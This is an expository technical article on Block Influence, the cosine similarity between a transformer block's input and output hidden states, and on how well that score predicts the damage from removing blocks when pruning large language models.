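# Cosine similarity between hidden states as a measure of layer importance, and what its locality hides

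## Transformer blocks, hidden states and what it means to remove a block

A large language model is a stack of similar processing stages called blocks. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Each block takes in a vector, a long list of numbers, for every piece of the text, adds something to it and passes the result to the next block. A common way to rate a block's importance is to compute the cosine similarity between the vector that enters it and the vector that leaves it. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If it is close to 1, the usual reading is that the block does little and that the model would work about as well without it. Engineers use such scores to choose which blocks to cut from a model, and interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, use them to argue about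 what different depths of a model do. Both groups assume that how much a block changes the vectors passing through it shows how much the block matters, but whether it does turns out to be a hard question.

### Tokens, hidden states and the parts of a block

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). They are trained to predict the next token from the ones before it. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, in a learned table. At every later depth, the token is represented by another vector of the same length, called its hidden state. Let h_l be the hidden state that enters block l, so that h_0 is the embedding. A model with L blocks ends with h_L, which a final matrix converts into one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers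 into probabilities.

A transformer block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both in detail. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, several attention heads each assign weights to that token and the ones before it, take a weighted sum of their transformed hidden states, and add the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the product, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Most papers use "layer" to mean the whole block.

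### The residual stream

Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for the block as a whole

h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l).

The vector f_l(h_l) is the block's update. In most models the feed-forward network takes as input the hidden state after attention has added to it, so the update is Attn_l(h_l) + FFN_l(h_l + Attn_l(h_l)). Through attention, a token's update also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the notation does not show.

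In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running sum of embedding and updates the "residual stream". They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one block adds stays there for later blocks to read unless one of them deletes it.

Applying the equation again and again, from the first block to the last, gives the final hidden state as a sum over blocks:

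h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + … + f_(L−1)(h_(L−1)).

On a quick reading, dropping one term out of 32 or 80 could hardly matter. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from this intuition and at once qualify it. It would hold if the terms were numerous and independent, for instance if every block computed its update from the original embedding. But each block computes its update from a hidden state that already contains the updates of all the blocks upstream, that is, nearer the input. Two blocks are enough to show the dependence:

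h_2 = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_0 + f_0(h_0)).

The first block's update appears twice, once as a term of the sum and once inside the input of the second block. With three blocks it appears four times, and each additional block doubles the count.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the same equation, explains that adding a vector v to the stream at some depth also changes every later update in a non-linear way, so the final hidden state does not simply shift by v. The sum correctly breaks down the final hidden state for one run of the model, but it is not enough to predict the result of a run in which one of the terms is different.

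Whether the residual equation holds exactly depends on where the model normalizes its vectors, which means rescaling them to a standard size to help keep training stable. The original transformer used post-norm, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) writes as y = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). The model adds the output of attention or the feed-forward network to the stream, then normalizes the sum. In pre-norm, y = x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)), the model normalizes only the copy that attention or the feed-forward network reads, and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Pre-norm became the common choice because it trains more easily; *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) traced the difference to large gradients near the output of post-norm models at the start of training. For pre-norm models, the residual equation and its unrolled sum hold exactly. Since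 nothing shrinks the stream between blocks, its vectors can grow very long with depth, exponentially in some observations that *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) cites.

Some recent models do not follow this equation. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) widens the single stream into several that mix with one another, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four streams. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum of earlier outputs, computing the weights separately for each token. Blocks in these models do not add an update to a single incoming vector, so one would have to redefine any comparison of a block's input with its output. Nearly all the evidence on block scores comes from models with one ordinary stream.

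### Skipping a block

Removing block l deletes its update for every token, so that h_(l+1) = h_l. *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (Jansen, Rausch and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the outputs of a block's two parts by a factor that is 1 if the block is kept and 0 if it is removed. The model still runs without the block because the residual stream carries h_l unchanged to the next block, which accepts vectors of the same length.

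Networks without such a bypass stop working when a layer is removed. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared two image classifiers: a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, and a residual network of 54 blocks. Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting most single blocks of the residual network made no noticeable difference. They attribute this difference to the number of routes data can take. The VGG network has only one route, which any deletion breaks. In the residual network, data can pass through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n routes, and deleting one block closes half of them.

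Survival is a weaker property than harmlessness. After the removal of block l, the next block computes its update from h_l, although training fitted it to inputs of the form h_l + f_l(h_l). Subtracting the new hidden state from the old one, just after that next block, leaves

f_l(h_l) + [f_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) − f_(l+1)(h_l)].

The first term is the removed block's update. The bracket is the error that the next block makes because its input has changed, and its size depends as much on that block's weights as on the removed block. Each later block then adds its own error. Gromov and colleagues call the altered input a "mismatch" and expect it, in general, to be very damaging. They argue that it does little harm only where hidden states change slowly from block to block, and that removing an early block should hurt more than removing a late one because the error reaches more blocks.

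How bad the mismatch is depends on how the model was trained and how much of it is removed. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, skipped random blocks during training, typically a fifth of them, and could then cut the model to a chosen depth with little loss. Ordinary transformers did poorly under the same cuts, which Fan and colleagues attributed to a lack of training with blocks missing. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed one block at a time from ordinary models of 12 to 48 blocks. They found that the models tolerated the loss of a middle block well and that only losing the first block was catastrophic. The two findings are compatible, since removing one block out of dozens is much milder than halving a shallow model. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections account for much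 of the tolerance by letting training build many partly redundant routes.

### Measuring the damage

Removal damage is the performance a model loses on a stated task when it skips a block and is not retrained. The definition must name the task because the measured damage from removing the same block can differ between tasks.

One measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that removing the last block of Llama2-7B raised its perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37.

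The other yardstick is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Here the floor matters. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving, offers four answers per question, so a model that has lost all relevant ability still scores about 25%. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, build this chance level, r, into their measure of a block's relevance:

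relevance = 1 − max(accuracy without the block − r, 0) / max(accuracy of the full model − r, 0).

If a model answers 65% of such questions correctly when intact and 45% without some block, the raw drop is 20 points and the relevance is 1 − 20/40, or one half, which means the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. A value of 1 means that accuracy has fallen to chance, and a negative value means that the model does better without the block. The measure is undefined for a task on which the full model is no better than chance.

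Removing blocks can worsen perplexity without lowering accuracy, so a block that looks dispensable on one task may matter on another. As Gromov and colleagues removed more blocks and briefly retrained the rest, accuracy on question answering held steady and then collapsed at a threshold, while the error in predicting ordinary text grew slowly and smoothly over the same range.

### Removing many blocks

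Pruning means removing parts of a trained network. Engineers who prune blocks seldom remove just one. They often remove a quarter of the blocks or more, using a score to choose which. To compute the score, they run a set of text, called a calibration set, through the model. If the score only compares hidden states, the text can be unlabelled; Men and colleagues used passages from PG19, a collection of books. A score based on accuracy requires questions with known answers.

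One-shot pruning scores every block of the intact model once and removes the lowest-scoring blocks together. Iterative pruning removes a single block, recomputes the scores on the shortened model and repeats. Iteration takes more computation, but it accounts for how each removal changes the inputs to later blocks. *GradMAP* (2026), which uses a gradient-based score, reports an average accuracy for LLaMA2-7B of 56.08% after iterative pruning and 50.07% after one-shot pruning. The gap may not be the same for other scores.

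Even iterative removal may miss the best set of blocks, because it always takes out the block whose removal seems least harmful at that step. Jansen and colleagues stress that the effect of removing one block depends strongly on which others are already gone, so whole sets of blocks have to be compared. There are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 blocks from a model of 32, and about 601 million ways to remove 16, far too many to benchmark each one.

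Many pruning methods end with healing, a short fine-tuning that lets the remaining blocks adjust to their new inputs. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a model such as Llama 2. Healing can repair much of the damage, which can hide a bad choice of blocks. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the blocks and then healed the model, even choosing the blocks at random gave competitive results. Good results after healing are therefore weak evidence that a score picked the right blocks.

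### Two families of measures

A local measure rates a block using only its input and output. The best-known one is Block Influence (BI), which Men and colleagues define as one minus the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over tokens.

An output-based measure rates a block by its effect on the model's final output or loss, usually by removing the block and measuring the change. Examples are the rise in perplexity and the fall in benchmark accuracy.

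Local measures are attractive because they are fast to compute. One pass over the calibration set yields BI for every block, whereas a measure that tests each removal needs a pass per block. Hinostroza and colleagues timed the removal of a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B with scores recomputed at every step. It took about 9 minutes on average with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with accuracy. In *Output-Aware Block Influence*, Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) try a compromise between the two approaches, estimating how much of a block's change reaches the output without having to remove the block.

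Engineers can easily justify removing whole blocks because it makes a model smaller and faster on standard hardware, with no special software, and they can test the result. If the similarity score picks the wrong blocks, the model loses some accuracy, which healing may partly restore. Interpretability researchers want to use the same score to understand what a block does. When Gromov and colleagues ask how a model stores knowledge, they reason that if question answering survives the loss of a block, that block's weights were not necessary for storing the answers. This inference rests on removing the block and testing the model. A researcher who infers a block's role from its similarity score alone skips that test and assumes that a small change to the hidden state means a small effect on the output.

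## How the similarity score is computed and what it measures

Written as a formula, the Block Influence that Men and colleagues introduced is

BI_l = 1 − average over tokens of (h_l · h_(l+1)) / (|h_l| |h_(l+1)|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity. The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |h| is the length of the vector h.

The formula averages over all tokens of all calibration texts, and one pass of those texts through the intact model produces every hidden state it needs. Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and a token enters a block as (3, 4) and leaves it as (4, 3). The inner product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the token contributes 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 to the average.

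The calibration set can be small. In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used 500 samples of pre-training text and report that selecting by cosine similarity gave the same blocks with all the pre-training data they tried. The whole model does not have to fit in memory, because BI is a local measure. He, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Matters in Transformers?* that one can score the blocks in order and unload the ones not in use.

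### Opposite signs and different scales

Papers disagree about which end of the scale means redundancy. With Men and colleagues' definition, a low BI means that the block barely turns its input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prune & Comp*, use the name "BI" for the average cosine itself, without subtracting it from one, so in their paper a high BI marks a block as redundant. Some papers call one minus the cosine the "cosine-similarity score", and a low cosine-similarity score then means a high cosine similarity. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), on pruning a family of vision models, moves the cosine from its natural range of −1 to 1 onto a range of 0 to 1, which halves all differences between blocks. For a single token whose input and output have a cosine of 0.98, the conventions give these values:

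| Convention | Value | A block that barely turns its input scores |
|---|---|---|
| BI as Men and colleagues define it | 0.02 | low |
| "BI" in *Prune & Comp* | 0.98 | high |
| Cosine moved onto the range 0 to 1 | 0.99 | high |
| Angle divided by pi (angular distance) | 0.064 | low |

### An earlier version for BERT

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) used this idea before it had its current name. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, they tried several ways of shortening 12-layer language models such as BERT and XLNet before fine-tuning them for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. One method, "contribution-based dropping", took the cosine between a layer's input and output for the special token representing the whole sentence. They averaged this cosine over a development set and dropped every layer whose average exceeded a threshold. The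 usable range was narrow, since thresholds above 0.95 selected no layers and thresholds below 0.9 selected more than half of them.

The method worked quite well in XLNet, where it selected layers 8 to 11 for removal at a threshold of 0.9. It did poorly in BERT, where it selected layers 3 and 5 at 0.95 and added 8 and 9 at 0.925. Sajjad and colleagues blamed the poor result on the lower layers in that selection. When they removed four or six layers, dropping the top ones, which requires no similarity score, worked better than any other strategy. All of these models had three epochs of fine-tuning after the layers were removed, so the comparison reflects what training could repair more than the immediate damage.

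### Variants

Gromov and colleagues measure the angle itself, divided by pi, and they measure it across n consecutive blocks:

d(h_l, h_(l+n)) = (1/π) arccos( h_l · h_(l+n) / (|h_l| |h_(l+n)|) ).

For a chosen n, they compute this distance for every possible starting block and remove the n consecutive blocks for which it is smallest. They use only the last token of each text. In these models each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state depends on the entire text. The drawback is that each text gives one measurement instead of hundreds or thousands. For their analysis, they averaged over 10,000 texts.

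According to "The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers", the choice between angle and cosine should not matter much. It cannot change a ranking based on one token, because a larger cosine always means a smaller angle, but it can change a ranking based on averages over tokens. Suppose block A gives every token a cosine of 0.98, while block B gives nine tokens in ten a cosine of 0.99 and the tenth 0.8. Block A changes the hidden states less by BI (0.020 against 0.029), but block B changes them less by average angular distance (0.061 against 0.064). The rankings differ because BI gives more weight to the few tokens whose hidden states rotate a lot.

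Measuring across several blocks changes the score more, because the distance across a group is not the sum of the distances within it. If one block turns a vector and the next turns it back, both have a high BI, but the distance across the pair is near zero. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared single-block BI with the cosine across a group of consecutive blocks. For seven blocks of LLaMA-2-7B, both criteria led to the same average perplexity, 33.87. For seven blocks of LLaMA-3-8B, the perplexity was 58.43 with single-block scores and 2,839.30 with the group score, which is high enough to make the model useless.

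He et al. score attention and the feed-forward network separately. They compare the hidden state before attention with the state after attention adds its output, and do the same for the feed-forward network. They include the residual stream on both sides because using either part's output alone would give a misleading comparison. In checkpoints of MAP-Neo-7B, attention had lower scores than the feed-forward network at every stage of training.

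A score for the whole block can hide large differences between its parts. In *SkipGPT*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states before and after each part of the last block of LLaMA-2-7B. For every token they examined, the cosine similarity was between 0.9 and 1 across attention and between 0 and 0.2 across the feed-forward network. In this case, the scores are consistent with the effects of removal. When Men and colleagues removed only the block's attention, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 7.65, and when they removed only its feed-forward network, it rose to 12.35.

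Relative magnitude is the length of the update divided by the length of the output, |f_l(h_l)| / |h_(l+1)|. It measures how much of the output the block supplied, regardless of the update's direction. Men and colleagues, who took the measure from earlier work by Samragh and colleagues, found that it worked almost as well as BI for choosing blocks.

One could also use the distance between input and output, or their inner product without dividing by the lengths. Chen, Hu and colleagues reject both because hidden states grow longer with depth, so distance makes input and output look similar in early blocks, and the inner product makes them look similar in late blocks. *PDTrim* (2025) reports hidden-state lengths in Qwen2.5-7B of 14 after the first block, 25 after the third, 116 after the fourth and 620 after the last. With 15% of the parameters removed, cosine similarity also gave better results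 than the two alternatives on that model and on OPT-13B. Dividing by length is therefore well justified, but it discards information.

### The geometry of the score

How much a token turns depends on two numbers. Let r = |f|/|h| be the length of the update relative to the input, and let φ be the angle between the update and the input. The inner product of input and output is

h · (h + f) = |h|² (1 + r cos φ),

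and the squared length of the output is

|h + f|² = |h|² (1 + 2r cos φ + r²).

Dividing the inner product by both lengths cancels |h| and leaves

cos(h, h + f) = (1 + r cos φ) / √(1 + 2r cos φ + r²).

For small r there is a simpler form. Split the update into a part along the input, of relative length r cos φ, and a part at right angles to it, of relative length r sin φ. Only the second part turns the vector, by an angle of roughly r sin φ radians. Since one minus the cosine of a small angle is about half its square, the token's contribution to BI is about

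r² sin²(φ) / 2.

The table gives exact values for five updates, with the input's length set to 1.

| Update | Length of output | BI | Relative magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right angle, r = 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Right angle, r = 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Right angle, r = 1 | 1.41 | 0.293 | 0.71 |
| Same direction, r = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Opposite direction, r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

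A BI of 0.019 corresponds to an update a fifth as long as the input, although it can look like a change of about two percent. Because BI depends on the square of r, it also exaggerates differences between blocks. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, measured r for the attention part of each block in the 40-block LLaMA-13B. It was about 1.4 in the first block, 0.3 from the fifth to the sixteenth, and 0.08 in the last. If these updates were at right angles to their inputs, a drop in r from 0.3 to 0.08, less than fourfold, would lower BI about thirteenfold, from 0.042 to 0.003.

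In the last two rows of the table, one update doubles the hidden state and the other halves it. Both have a BI score of exactly 0, the same as a block that does nothing. The doubling update is a counterexample to Saikumar and Varghese's argument that a cosine of 1 forces the update to be zero. Their argument assumes that the output has the same length as the input, which a cosine of 1 does not guarantee. Their conclusion that late attention updates are small is better supported by the measured values of r, which depend on length.

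The formula also shows why deep blocks tend to score low, because an update of fixed length turns a long vector less than a short one. Men and colleagues prove that in a pre-norm model with random, untrained weights, the length of the hidden state grows like the square root of depth while the updates stay bounded. If the updates have roughly constant length and are orthogonal to the hidden state, r² is inversely proportional to depth, so even before training, a block at depth 40 has about a quarter of the BI of a block at depth 10. The proof covers only the start of training, but they observed the same high similarity in trained models.

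### Changes of length

Real blocks change the length of the hidden state considerably. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much its entries grow on average across each block of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The entries grew across every block, and the largest increase, in an early block, was more than 70%.

The length of a hidden state matters even in a pre-norm model. Each block normalizes the copy it reads but adds its update to the unnormalized stream, so the same update turns a longer vector less. Suppose a block doubles a hidden state from length 1 to length 2, and the next block adds an update of length 0.4 at right angles. The vector turns by about 11 degrees. Without the doubling block, the next block reads the same normalized input and produces the same update, but adds it to a vector of length 1, which turns by about 22 degrees. Removing the doubling block nearly doubles the rotation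 from the next block, even though the doubling block had a BI of 0.

*Prune & Comp* corrects for the lost growth in the hidden state's length with a single number per removed block. Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much the block lengthened the hidden state on average, then multiply the embeddings and the output weights of all earlier blocks by that factor. Normalization cancels the factor in each earlier block's input, so the hidden state reaches the point of removal with its direction unchanged and its length restored. The correction needs no training and adds no computation at inference.

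They tested it on LLaMA-3-8B with seven of its 32 blocks removed according to cosine similarity. The intact model had an average perplexity of 8.54 on three collections of text:

| Method | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| One-shot removal | 58.43 |
| Iterative removal | 38.37 |
| One-shot removal with length correction | 37.39 |
| Iterative removal with length correction | 27.16 |

Length correction alone removed about two fifths of the excess perplexity. With five blocks removed, the full method lowered perplexity from 28.73 to 14.56 and raised retained question-answering performance from 89.18% to 93.19%. On MMLU the gain was small, from 57.64% to 58.98%.

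These numbers show that lost length causes part of the damage, and BI contains no information about that loss. They do not show that using BI led to the wrong choice of blocks because it ignores length. Every block adds length, so removing any of them leaves a gap, and the correction also lowered perplexity when Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose the blocks by their effect on perplexity. The correction does not always help. With five blocks of Qwen3-8B chosen by their effect on perplexity, it reduced the share of question-answering performance kept from 91.98% to 89.22%.

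Scaling all tokens by one factor is also a crude correction. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) reports hidden-state entries above 1,000 at a few tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker and separating punctuation. A scale estimated with those tokens may not suit any of the others. The paper's method first rotates the hidden states to spread the extreme values over all entries, then rescales them.

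In *PCC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object that cosine distance measures direction and ignores magnitude, but they correct only a few channels (entries of the hidden state). In four models, they compared the hidden states on either side of a cut and found that the 0.5% of channels with the largest variation (20 of the 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B) varied between 4 and 60 times as much as the average channel. The variation is thus strongly concentrated, though these channels hold at most about 30% of the total. For each of them, they fit a scale and a shift that bring its value before the cut close to its value after it.

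With seven blocks removed by BI, this repair lowered the perplexity of LLaMA3-8B from 57.77 to 27.74 and that of LLaMA2-7B from 18.45 to 14.50. Rescaling channels separately changes a vector's direction as well as its length, so *PCC* is weaker evidence about length than *Prune & Comp*, which uses a single factor. Choosing the seven blocks by perplexity instead gave LLaMA3-8B a much lower perplexity of 13.11 without any repair. *SimDiff* (2026) accounts for magnitude earlier, by adding terms for the size of the change to the cosine score.

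### Direction, very large entries and averaging

BI also does not depend on which way a vector turns. In a model with 4,096 channels, any hidden state has 4,095 mutually perpendicular directions at right angles to it. An update of a given length produces the same BI along each of them, whether or not later blocks use that direction.

Very large entries make the score even less sensitive. Suppose that one entry of a hidden state is 1,000 and that all the others together have length 50. If a block replaced those others with a vector of the same length at right angles to the original, the cosine would still be 0.9975, and BI would be only 0.0025.

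Hidden states of this kind occur mostly at the first token of a text. *OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) compared the normalized hidden states of the same token at different depths. In Mistral-7B, the first token's hidden states after the second layer all had cosines close to 1 with one another. The hidden state of a token at position 50 also changed little from one block to the next, but the small changes accumulated until the late states no longer resembled the early ones. Shin and colleagues link the first token's stability to a few extremely large entries that the residual stream carries forward. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found the same stability in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's direction also hardly depended on the input text.

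How much such tokens distort a similarity score depends on the order of the calculation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) first averaged the vectors of all tokens and then took the cosine. Almost all pairs of words, even random ones, had a similarity of about 1.000. One early token dominated the average, so it had to be left out.

BI computes the cosine for each token before averaging, so every token counts equally, regardless of the length of its vector. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the first token accounts for less than 0.05% of the average, so it should barely affect BI on long calibration texts. In a 20-token question it makes up 5%, and if its vector does not change direction at all while the other tokens' scores average 0.1, BI falls only to 0.095. The effect could be larger in models that also have very large entries at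 punctuation marks, since those tokens are more common. Gromov and colleagues avoid the first token by using only the last.

Weighting all tokens equally also makes rare changes nearly disappear. A block that turns one token in a thousand by a right angle and leaves the rest unchanged has a BI of 0.001. Zhao and colleagues measured differences between individual tokens using 15 consecutive tokens from a book and the 64 attention and feed-forward parts of LLaMA-2-7B. They counted a part as important for a token if the cosine across it was below 0.6. The token "plan" had 13 important parts and "an" had 8. The attention part of layer 31 had a cosine high enough to count as redundant for all 15 tokens, while that of layer 4 did so for only three. Fifteen tokens from one sentence cannot show how common such differences are, but they show that a block's average can combine tokens the block leaves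 almost unchanged with tokens it turns sharply.

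## Why a small change was taken as a sign of redundancy

BI measures how far a block turns the hidden state. Calling a block redundant because its BI is low takes a further argument, and pruning papers commonly rely on some form of this one:

1. Removing a block that returns its input unchanged has no effect.
2. Removing a block that nearly returns its input has almost no effect.
3. Deep blocks of pre-norm models nearly return their input.
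4. So the deep blocks are redundant.

The argument is still in use. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) argues that, in a residual architecture, very high similarity between neighbouring layers means the later layer adds little new information. The paper labels a group of late layers with similarities above 95% "idle".

The first premise holds exactly. If a block's update is zero for every token, removing the block does not change anything the model computes at later depths. A BI of 0 does not guarantee this, because BI ignores changes in the hidden state's length.

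The second premise is less secure. A transformer computes a continuous function, so a small enough change to a hidden state has a small effect on the output, but how small it must be depends on the blocks that follow. If each later block widens the difference between the intact and shortened runs by 10%, the difference after 20 blocks is 6.7 times its original size. At 30% per block, it is 190 times. The premise therefore assumes that later blocks do not magnify small differences. BI does not measure whether they do. Hinostroza and colleagues constructed a transformer in which removing the block with the lowest BI reduces accuracy from 100% to zero.

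### Hidden states that change slowly

Gromov and colleagues defend the second premise by arguing that the mismatch caused by a removal stays small where hidden states change slowly with depth. They write this condition as

h_l ≈ h_(l−1) + ε,

where ε is much shorter than the hidden state, and expect it to hold after the first few blocks. In their view, "lens" studies strongly suggest such slow change. These studies convert intermediate hidden states into next-token probabilities and follow the prediction from block to block.

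The approximation covers only the hidden state one block after the cut, and Gromov and colleagues acknowledge that the error then cascades through the later blocks. They set out to test three hypotheses, numbered from 0:

- (0) It should be possible to prune layers of a residual network.
- (1) Pruning deeper layers should work better.
- (2) Groups of layers that one can prune successfully should have outputs similar to their inputs.

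The expectation about deeper layers follows from the cascade, and would make sense even if all blocks had the same BI. The expectation about similarity is that if a group of blocks can be pruned successfully, its input and output will be very similar. An engineer who picks blocks by their score needs the converse, that if the input and output are very similar, the group can be pruned successfully. Even if every removable group had similar inputs and outputs, many groups that can't be removed could have them too.

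### Why pre-norm models have high similarity

Researchers noticed the similarity before they used it to prune large language models. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on faster inference, measured it in seven sizes of the OPT model. In OPT-175B, the cosine similarity between the hidden states of consecutive layers was around 0.99 from the second layer onward. The paper traced this to the residual stream, whose vectors were much longer than the updates each layer added to them.

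Men and colleagues derived the same effect from pre-norm. Their proof that hidden states grow like the square root of depth, while updates stay bounded, leads to a lower limit on the cosine across the block at depth L:

cosine ≥ Θ(√(L/(L+1))) − O(√(1/(L+1))).

The symbols Θ and O hide constant factors. The subtracted term allows for an update that points against its input. This term shrinks with depth, so the bound approaches 1. The paper infers from this that a deep block's role may be relatively small and that removing the block may have relatively little impact. Inferring the effect of removal from a bound on the angle still requires the second premise.

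They also trained a 32-layer model in pre-norm and post-norm versions and found that similarity during training was higher with pre-norm. The post-norm run diverged after about 26 billion of a planned 200 billion tokens, so the comparison covers only early training. It supports the claim that pre-norm is a cause of high similarity. Showing that pre-norm also makes layers redundant would require evidence that the pre-norm model tolerated layer removal better, and they report no such test.

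### The pruning results

The argument was persuasive because removing the blocks worked. Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the blocks from four models, those with the lowest BI, without retraining. They tested the pruned models on 13 benchmarks, including MMLU and XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of an article.

| Model | Blocks removed | Average score | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
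| Llama-2-7B | 9 of 32 | 47.78 → 41.24 | 45.39 → 43.96 | 19.40 → 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 of 40 | 55.14 → 50.53 | 55.00 → 54.69 | 23.45 → 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 9 of 32 | 57.67 → 49.08 | 53.87 → 45.77 | 20.82 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 10 of 40 | 62.31 → 54.43 | 59.50 → 52.11 | 25.02 → 15.14 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table, which gives the pruned Llama-2-13B an MMLU score of 54.69, while the running text gives 52.2. The pruned models kept 85% to 92% of their average score, more than with any of the three rival methods. Models pruned with the best rival, LaCo, which merges neighbouring layers, kept 74% to 86%.

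The averages somewhat overstate how much ability the pruned models kept, because they include the score a model would get by guessing. Llama-2-7B fell from 71.26 to 53.02 on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense on which guessing scores about 25. It kept 74% of its original score but only 61% of its margin over chance. Scores for writing summaries collapsed in both 7B models. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model generates many tokens, and that larger models are more robust.

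Whether blocks seem redundant depends heavily on the task. In their own experiment with a quantized Llama-2-7B, which stores its weights at lower precision, removing nine blocks raised the MMLU score slightly, from 43.17 to 43.35, but also raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78.

In all four models of the main experiment, BI selected consecutive deep blocks. Counting from 0, these were 21 to 29 in Llama-2-7B, 22 to 30 in Baichuan2-7B, and 26 to 35 in both 13B models. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of choosing blocks with similar inputs and outputs from that of choosing deep ones. Men and colleagues did try removing blocks from the end of the model backward, regardless of similarity, which worked well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity.

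Gromov and colleagues removed even more blocks, using angular distance across groups of blocks to prune seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat until they had removed 45% to 55% of the blocks in the Llama-2 family, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family, and then dropped to chance. Retraining the pruned models, called healing, improved accuracy only modestly and let them lose slightly more blocks before the drop, so it was not the main reason accuracy had stayed flat. Without healing, the error in predicting ordinary text also jumped at about the same points.

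These direct tests of removal establish that Llama-2-70B can lose close to half its blocks and still answer MMLU questions, but they are weaker evidence that similarity identifies the right blocks. Gromov and colleagues compared their method with a simpler rule that doesn't measure similarity. The rule keeps the last block, removes the ones just before it, and then heals the model with a short fine-tuning. On Llama-2-70B, the two methods gave similar results after healing. Similarity preserved accuracy slightly better before the drop in accuracy, while the simple rule perhaps delayed that drop a little. Before healing, the simple rule's accuracy fell rapidly toward chance, and its prediction error rose quickly even when few blocks were missing. Similarity thus helped find a cut that did less immediate damage, but healing removed most of that advantage.

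The last block is an exception to the rule that deep blocks are dispensable. Men and colleagues acknowledge that its importance contradicts their mathematical explanation, and suggest that its feed-forward network acts as part of the classifier that turns hidden states into tokens. Gromov and colleagues found that groups of blocks including the last one had the largest or nearly the largest angular distances, and concluded that one should never drop it. The last block therefore contradicts the claim that deep blocks barely change their input, but it isn't evidence against using BI, which gives it a high score.

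### What accumulation alone produces

High similarity can arise even when all blocks contribute equally. Suppose every block adds an update of length 1 at right angles to all earlier updates, and ignore the embedding. After m updates, the hidden state has length √m. The next block adds one more, making the length √(m+1). Since the new update has no component along the old sum, the inner product of input and output is m, and

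cosine = m / (√m · √(m+1)) = √(m/(m+1)).

The table applies this to a stack of 32 blocks. The last column compares the sum of all 32 updates with the sum without the block's own update.

| Updates already in the stream (m) | Cosine across the next block | BI | Cosine between final sums with and without its update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.984 |
| 31 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0.984 |

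Block Influence (BI) falls more than eighteenfold from the second block to the last, yet removing any one block's update changes the final sum by the same amount. With a threshold of 95% similarity, the last 22 of these 32 blocks would be classed as redundant.

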